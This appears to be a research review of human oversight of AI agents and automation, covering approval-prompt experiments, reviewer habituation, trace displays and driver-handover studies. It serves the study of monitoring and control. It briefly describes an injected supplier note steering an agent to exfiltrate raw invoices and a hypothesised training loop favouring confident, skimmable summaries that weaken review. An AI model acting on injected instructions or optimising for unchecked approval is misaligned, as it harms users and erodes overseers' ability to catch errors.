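Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people notice an automated system's errors. Participants used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed one, and participants had to catch it. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

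After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. The changes apparently gave people a reason to keep checking. In a separate test, participants who had only the engines to watch caught failures very efficiently, regardless of whether reliability was constant or variable.

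The single-task result shows that participants could recognize a failure when they looked for one. Competing work was an essential part of the problem. Automation complacency in this sense means checking a usually reliable system less and therefore missing its failures. The term describes behaviour and does not imply laziness. Users of agents commonly have competing work, because many delegate a task so they can do something else.

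In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency affects beginners and experts alike and that simple practice can't overcome it. They similarly concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which produces two types of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, they follow the system's advice although it is wrong. The review treats complacency and bias as overlapping products of how people direct their attention, so telling staff that the system is fallible is unlikely to be enough to prevent either.

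### What the supervisor no longer knows

A person who looks at the right moment can still miss an error if they don't understand what they see. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the jobs it least prepares them for. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable or slow, then ask that operator to monitor the machine and take over the cases it can't handle, which are likely to be the difficult ones. Meanwhile, the operator's skills deteriorate from lack of practice.

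The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operator gets at taking over. An operator who takes over twice a year, rather than every day, must handle an unusual failure with rusty skills and outdated knowledge of the process. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, citing research in which developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review and struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

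*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examines how people can lose situation awareness within a single session. Situation awareness means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice, and then made the system fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Their awareness probably fell because they had gone from actively working through the problem to passively receiving the system's results.

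This kind of loss mainly lengthens the time a person needs to understand a problem. A developer who wrote a migration script knows which table holds live orders, but one who watched an agent write it may have to work that out after the alarm, which uses up part of the response window. Research has found similar delays when a car returns control to a driver who has stopped paying attention to the road.

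These findings come largely from cockpits, control rooms and vehicles. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. They questioned how far the results transfer to office work, because such studies typically involve sensory and motor tasks, often in an emergency. Someone reviewing an agent's report can often pause, search and reread, which a pilot in a falling aircraft can't do. But an office error may be harder to recognize than a warning light, since a wrong figure can look exactly like a correct one.

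### Does a second person help?

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two reviewers miss different errors. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). But if the same features of the task cause both to miss the same errors, the pair will still miss 30%. Real pairs fall somewhere between these figures, unless working together makes each person less careful.

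*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flights. The crews were just as likely to overlook a problem that the automated aid hadn't flagged, and to follow the aid's advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training about automation bias reduced the second type of error but not the first. This is a little more encouraging than Parasuraman and Manzey's later conclusion, but overlooking unflagged problems is the error that matters most when an agent reports that all is well.

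Becker and colleagues cite one visual search experiment in which using two searchers reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images, so two readers can be a reasonable benchmark in some settings. The benefit probably depends on whether they examine the material separately, because a reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved an action has one more reason to trust it.

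### Is checking less actually a mistake?

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to calling any of this complacency. Attention is limited, and a person who checks a reliable instrument as often as an unreliable one wastes some of it. They consider an operator complacent only if the operator checks less often than the optimal strategy requires. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, since even someone who checks at the optimal rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something breaks. They add, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that the supposed complacency may be "the fault of poor systems design".

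Participants in the 1993 experiment had other tasks to perform, so the number of failures they missed can't by itself show that they divided their attention badly. To find out, a researcher has to calculate the best way to divide attention between the tasks and compare it with what participants did.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson modelled a flight simulation with one automated task, assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The optimal strategy was the same whether the automation was more or less reliable, so high reliability didn't justify checking less in this simulation. When they applied the model to existing data, the monitoring behaviour of people with constant, highly reliable automation had the higher penalty.

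The participants' monitoring became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made it less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency didn't explain the poor performance. The participants may instead have started with a bad strategy and slowly improved it.

The optimal checking rate is much harder to calculate outside a simulator. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, presents the criticism that nobody can rigorously define this rate for real supervisory work, which makes it easy to allege complacency in hindsight. Someone supervising an agent would need to know how often it makes dangerous errors, how much harm each would do and how likely a check is to catch one, and few users know any of these.

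Moray and Inagaki are right that a missed error is poor evidence of a careless person. But their objection doesn't apply to all of the research, since Mackworth's observers had nothing else to do in the basic version of his test and still missed more signals as time passed. The objection also doesn't change how many errors get through, so an organization that relies on a reviewer to stop dangerous actions has the same problem whether the reviewer is negligent or dividing their attention perfectly.

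### A safer agent with a less useful reviewer

A hypothetical agent that needs a person's approval for every action can illustrate the combined effect. In the older version, one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer misses 30% of these. In the newer version, only one in 10,000 is dangerous, but the reviewer has grown used to harmless requests and misses 80%. These miss rates are invented, but the experiments on rare targets make a large increase plausible.

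| Per 1,000 actions | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions proposed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share that the reviewer misses | 30% | 80% |
| Dangerous actions that get through | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Dangerous actions that the reviewer stops | 0.7 | 0.02 |

The newer arrangement is almost four times as safe, even though its reviewer stops one thirty-fifth as many dangerous actions. Without a reviewer, 0.1 dangerous actions per 1,000 would get through from the newer agent, still fewer than get through from the older agent with a reviewer.

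Whether the reviewer is worth keeping depends on the cost of an error. Suppose each check takes 30 seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, so a check costs 50 cents. With the older agent, stopping one dangerous action takes about 1,430 checks and costs roughly $714. With the newer agent, it takes 50,000 checks and costs $25,000. If a typical dangerous action does $20,000 of damage, checking every action saves money with the older agent but loses money with the newer one.

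This supports Moray and Inagaki's point, but the result depends on the 80% miss rate. If the reviewer still missed only 30%, stopping a dangerous action by the newer agent would cost about $7,100, and checking would still be worth the money. The evidence on breaks and planted targets suggests that some improvement is possible, but no experiment described here kept people that alert when errors were as rare as one in 10,000 actions.

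A smaller gain in reliability can even let more dangerous actions through. If the agent's dangerous actions fall only by half, to one in 2,000, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 30% to 70%, then 0.35 dangerous actions get through per 1,000 actions instead of 0.3. The tenfold improvement avoids this because the miss rate can't rise above 100%, which is only a little more than three times the original 30%.

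These are rates per action, and people tend to give a more reliable machine more to do. If the newer agent takes ten times as many actions as the older one in the same period, 0.8 dangerous actions get through, compared with 0.3 for the older agent. The reviewer would also have ten times as many requests to read, which could raise the miss rate further.

The approval log is a poor guide to how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions. In 10,000 actions, the newer agent would propose one dangerous action on average, and the reviewer would have a one-in-five chance of stopping it. Most logs of that length would therefore contain no correct refusals, and a manager couldn't tell from such a log whether the reviewer had missed a dangerous action or the agent hadn't proposed one.

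## How much do people catch when they supervise AI agents?

When a person stops supervising an agent, the protection lost depends on how many harmful actions they were stopping. In experiments with AI agents, people caught between about one in seven and three in four. The highest rates come from experiments in which harmful requests were common and reviewers had plenty of information about them, and few people supervise agents under those conditions.

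### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

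The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
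| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that users tire of confirming actions, but he pointed out on his blog that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If either a tester's refusal or auto mode's block had been enough to stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If the testers and the software had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

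The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been fast workers who read little from the start. Still, the drop is large, and it agrees with the older experiments on long watches and rare targets.

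Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is hard to tell whether they failed to recognize the danger or were reluctant to interrupt the work. Users of the real product refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were both poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones (a sensitivity, or d′, of about 0.8) and very reluctant to refuse (a criterion of about 1.9). A reviewer with the same sensitivity who refused 16% of harmless commands would catch about 41% of dangerous ones, but would interrupt the agent's legitimate work about five times as often.

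### Testers and real users

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way. We can be much less sure that other people would behave the same way.

A developer who has spent a month building a database has a strong reason to read a command that would erase it, and may know which folder holds the only copy of a file. The testers had no such stake or knowledge, so 13.6% could be too low for people working on their own projects. Other features of the experiment could make it too high. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work can look ordinary.

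The experiment therefore gives a good estimate of how often someone clicking through prompts on an unfamiliar project will notice an obvious danger, but not of what an engineer would catch while changing a live payment system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. We can't conclude much from that rate alone, because most prompts concern routine commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply accept everything it proposes.

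Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers with a stake in the result on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had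 not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not directly measure code quality. The data show fewer visible signs of checking as reviewers gained experience, but they don't show that reviewers missed more problems.

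### Requests that anyone can understand

People without technical training did much better in a different kind of test. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were part of the assigned task and seven that went beyond it. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those that were part of it.

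This task was easier than approving commands because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, the session took only about 11 minutes, and the prompts described each action in plain language. But the result depends heavily on which actions the experimenter chose. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants who approved the phone call probably noticed that it was extra and welcomed it, so not every approval was an oversight failure.

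### Defects that pass the tests

Many users skip the steps and check only the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check such work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks that participants had to pass before submitting, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

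Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they had checked the work properly.

In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal the bug. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, but only if the participant realized that the total should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each task.

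| Point reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. Most people checked, but many checked the wrong thing, for example by asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't recognize what it meant. Programming skill helped, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

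Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company, so the interviews can't show how common this is.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the group with the intervening task, and the defects varied in difficulty, with resolution rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, a user who has just caught an agent's mistake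 will check its next task closely but may be less careful by the one after that.

### What the reviewer can see

A careful reviewer can still approve a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on auto-approve, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

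Sometimes the harm lies in steps before the one the user is asked to approve. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is unremarkable, so nothing in the request gives the user a reason to refuse.

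In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used cases like this to compare four approval screens. They assigned 20 volunteers to each screen, and each volunteer judged six harmless and six unsafe requests. The d′ values below come from the published approval rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | d′ | Median time |
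|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

Reviewers with more information refused more requests, both safe and unsafe, but they weren't just more suspicious, because d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, also rose. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help with violations that depended on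 several earlier steps, where reviewers approved seven of 30 with either the log or the last screen.

Better screens also take longer to read. For someone who answers 200 prompts a day, going from 16 to 33 seconds per prompt would increase the daily total from about 54 minutes to 1 hour and 51 minutes.

The larger problem, as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, is that half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe. Reviewers using the last screen refused 14% of harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, reviewers refusing at that rate would mistakenly refuse almost 190 harmless requests for each unsafe one they stopped. Few users would put up with this for long. They would probably become more willing to approve requests, and would then catch fewer of the unsafe ones.

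Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied traces, which are records of an agent's steps, stated reasons and screenshots. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that browses the web. In one task of the first study, the agent compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price after failing to find it, and only three participants noticed.

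The second study compared ways of summarizing the trace. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognized 65%, although the tasks differed. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, which can be sensible even when it contains a wrong number.

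For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface, with links to the evidence for each. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds with it and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% without it. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but a clearer display can evidently make people more confident without helping them find more errors.

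### Oversight that wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that these failures get worse the longer a person supervises agents. Supervising an agent takes attention, knowledge of the task and independent judgement. A person who approves an agent's work all day gets tired and does less of the work that keeps their knowledge and judgement in practice, so their approvals become less careful.

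They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and train later models to earn more of them. If the people approving are tired, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken the next round of review further. This could happen without any developer intending it, as long as approval no longer reliably reflects careful review.

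The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's figures support a decline within a session, but this decline might disappear after a rest. For long-term loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other automation and other uses of AI. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is quite different from approving an agent's commands. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't report a case of it.

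But in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that participants resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they were shown how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain part of this improvement, but the result suggests that people can get better at overseeing an agent when they learn what they missed. An ordinary approval prompt gives no such feedback, and a user who approves a harmful command may never find out.

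Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for developers and some for the organizations that use agents.

| Remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind |
| Decision design | People approve only what needs human judgement, and see related changes as one batch |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers track review times and plant known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them |
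| Training and exercises | Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and work in shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers know the subject, gain nothing from approving and have no targets that reward volume |

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies. Breaks and planted errors have the best support, which comes from the older experiments on vigilance and visual search. Friction is more doubtful because making people wait didn't help them find rare targets. Requiring them to answer a question may help more than a delay. Mitchell and colleagues concede that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of review quality can stop working once people know they are judged on it. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

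Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine, they reply, returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize. The second is that better tools and explanations would help. They agree, but say that using these takes the same attention that people are running out of, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study supports this. The third is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the people giving them.

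But the last objection has some merit even if agents aren't perfectly aligned. The newer agent in the earlier cost example was safer overall, even though its reviewer missed a larger share of the dangerous actions.

### Fewer and larger questions

A more hopeful view is that people review badly because they have to answer too many small questions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than the user's preferences. In Turan's simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending a reviewer every action was less safe than sending only some, though this follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires.

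The best evidence for this view comes from Claude Code, where users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users clearly read plans more critically. But they can reject a plan because they have changed their mind or prefer a different design, so the 39% measures how involved users are, not how many dangerous plans they catch. Plans also leave out important details. In the online shop example, "remove leftover test data" would have been a good line in a plan, and the mistake became visible only in the command that named the customer orders table.

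A question can also cover too much of the agent's work. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent that made mistakes while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Participants finished 13.5% faster with several checkpoints along the way than with a single check at the end, and each check took 38% less time. Checkpoints saved the most time when the agent went wrong early, and 81% of participants preferred them. The study measured time, not missed errors, so its results show that medium-sized questions are efficient but not that people answer them more accurately.

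Yan's experiment more directly tested the effect of asking people fewer questions. Participants who had to allow or deny all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each request and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted actions. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task and should have been refused. This group spent about 12 seconds on each request but blocked only 53.9% of the unwanted actions. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, usually choosing to have the assistant ask first. They saw about 11 requests each and approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that reached them. Yan found no reliable difference in how much control this group and the others felt they had.

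## What does research on driver handover show?

Experiments with AI agents have mostly measured whether people catch an error that is in front of them. Research on automated cars also measures how long people take to resume control, because a car that can't handle a situation may have to hand over to someone who is reading or watching a film. Researchers have timed this handover in simulators and on roads, mostly since about 2010, and companies have tried it on public roads.

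### Who responds when the car can't cope

The engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation), in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in who must respond when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. The driver must respond at once to anything the car handles badly, including a hazard it hasn't detected.

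At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat may look away but must take over on request. The car can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request. In one of SAE International's examples, a car in a traffic jam reaches a crash scene that it can't handle, and the user takes over and steers around the crash.

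At Level 4, the car must deal with its own failures. If a trip can't or shouldn't continue, the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. On a motorway, it might leave the traffic lanes before stopping. In a city centre, it might switch on its hazard lights, park at the roadside and call for help. After some failures, a car can only stop where it is, so a car in a minimal risk condition isn't always in a safe place.

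| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds to a failure | What happens if the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, at once, with or without a warning | Depends on the car; some brake to a stop |
| 3 | The car | The user, on request | The vehicle may make a controlled stop in its lane |
| 4 | The car | The car | The car reaches a minimal risk condition by itself |

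Level 2 therefore requires attended operation. Level 3 allows intermittent supervision, with the supervisor seconds away. A car can run unattended only at Level 4 and above.

SAE International treats driving and responding to a failure as separate abilities, so a car may drive well but be unable to stop safely when something breaks. Some Level 3 cars can pull over by themselves when the hard shoulder is clear, but they remain at Level 3 because they can't do so in every case. The same distinction applies to software. An agent might move a company's data successfully on 99 nights out of 100 but have no safe way to stop halfway through on the night something fails.

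The levels describe the role that designers expect a person to play, which may not be what the person actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control "still has the role of driver", as SAE International puts it. Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels for agents have the same limitation.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handover. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request to take over and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. Researchers typically detect this when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Putting a hand on the wheel doesn't count, because it may only be a reflex.

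The review cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues (2019). Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Four vehicle manufacturers reported another 1,143 cases, with company averages from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues point out that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, where much of this research takes place.

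Most drivers take over quickly but a few take much longer, so the average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. In simulations described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers who weren't in a critical situation needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. They recommended that designers consider this range as well as the average. Suppose nine drivers in ten need 2 seconds and the tenth needs 12. The average is 3 seconds, but a car that allows 7 seconds would give one driver in ten too little time.

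The situation on the road can matter more than what the driver was doing before. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers with no other task needed an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added at most 0.4 seconds. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, found a similar pattern in a simulator. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres when they had to avoid a pedestrian than when they came upon a crash, while conversation and a memory task had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. But these were mild distractions, and other studies have found that reading makes drivers slower to take over and their takeovers less stable.

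### How much time to allow

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the driver must be in control. It depends on the car's speed and on how far ahead its sensors can detect a problem. At 120 km/h, the car must recognize a problem 233 metres away to give the driver 7 seconds.

Experiments commonly give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but some researchers consider this too short. Gold and colleagues found that drivers given 7 seconds poorly understood the situation around them. Researchers recommend times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they tested different speeds and traffic, and partly because they disagree about what counts as a good takeover.

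Liang and colleagues propose splitting the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time a driver has left for the manoeuvre after beginning to steer or brake. In the studies compared, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to begin, and the recommended time budgets allowed another 6 seconds after that, so most of the budget is buffer.

Takeover time also depends on how long the driver has. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), drivers took 2.07 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds to take over and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. People apparently look around before acting when they have time to, so a quick takeover can be a sign that the driver had no time to think.

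Giving drivers more time to take over helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between this time budget and the outcome as an upside-down U, which they inferred from earlier studies and haven't measured. If the budget is too short, drivers overreact or crash. If it is longer than needed, safety stops improving, the handover becomes inefficient and uncomfortable, and drivers may mistake the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The best budget also seems to vary, since one study suggested 10 seconds while older people in another preferred 45 seconds over 15.

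Liang and colleagues therefore favour time budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation. The car would predict how long the driver needs to take over, add a buffer and issue its request that far in advance. This works only if the car can reliably assess the driver's state and detect the problem early enough to give that much notice.

### Holding the wheel without being in control

When automation hands over control, a driver can start steering long before they steer well. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied this in a simulator at the University of Leeds and analysed results from 37 experienced drivers. The simulated car drove itself at up to 70 mph along a three-lane motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

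In both drives, participants took about 10 seconds to resume control. They then made exaggerated steering corrections for another 10 to 15 seconds, and their steering steadied only after 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 1.25 kilometres in 40 seconds.

Drivers did better when the automation switched off on schedule, and they kept their eyes on the road more consistently. In the other drive, the automation switched off because drivers were looking away, and their gaze was then erratic for up to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues attribute the difference to drivers expecting the scheduled handovers, but drivers were also less attentive before the unscheduled ones.

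Merat (2017) later pointed out in a presentation that drivers can touch the wheel or brake within three seconds, but that this doesn't mean they have safe and effective control.

It also makes a driver's readiness hard to check. Many cars monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and their eyes are on the road. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found both signs to be only weakly related to a safe takeover. Even a model that used several physiological measurements predicted only moderately well whether a driver would control the car well in the first three seconds. OpenAI's watch mode for agents relies on similarly weak signs of attention.

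### Failures without a request

Takeover time is measured from the car's request to take over, so it doesn't include the time a person needs to notice a problem that the car has missed. Drivers of Level 2 cars have to notice such problems themselves.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator to study these silent failures. As the car overtook traffic on a country road, it steered towards a motorcyclist without giving any warning, and only the driver could prevent a collision. The drivers knew in advance that the system might fail in this way.

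The experiment compared two ways of correcting the car. In one, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In the other, the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough. Drivers reported feeling less in control when the car resisted them or seemed to have different intentions. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because the drivers were few and similar in age. Still, a user could easily feel the same loss of control with an agent that restores a file each time the user deletes it.

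### Google's commuters

Google tried handover with ordinary drivers before most of this research appeared. In autumn 2012, the company lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew a camera was recording them.

Google described the outcome in its October 2015 monthly report on the project. The volunteers liked the cars but quickly came to trust them too much. While the car was going 65 mph, one man turned around to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google considered features that would keep drivers alert enough to take over, then decided to build cars that would never need a passenger to do so.

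This is the company's own account, and it omits how many volunteers stopped paying attention and for how long. But the volunteers had clear instructions and knew about the camera, so it is harder to blame their behaviour on a lack of training.

### Uber's lone operator

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table uses the timings in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

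| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
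| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

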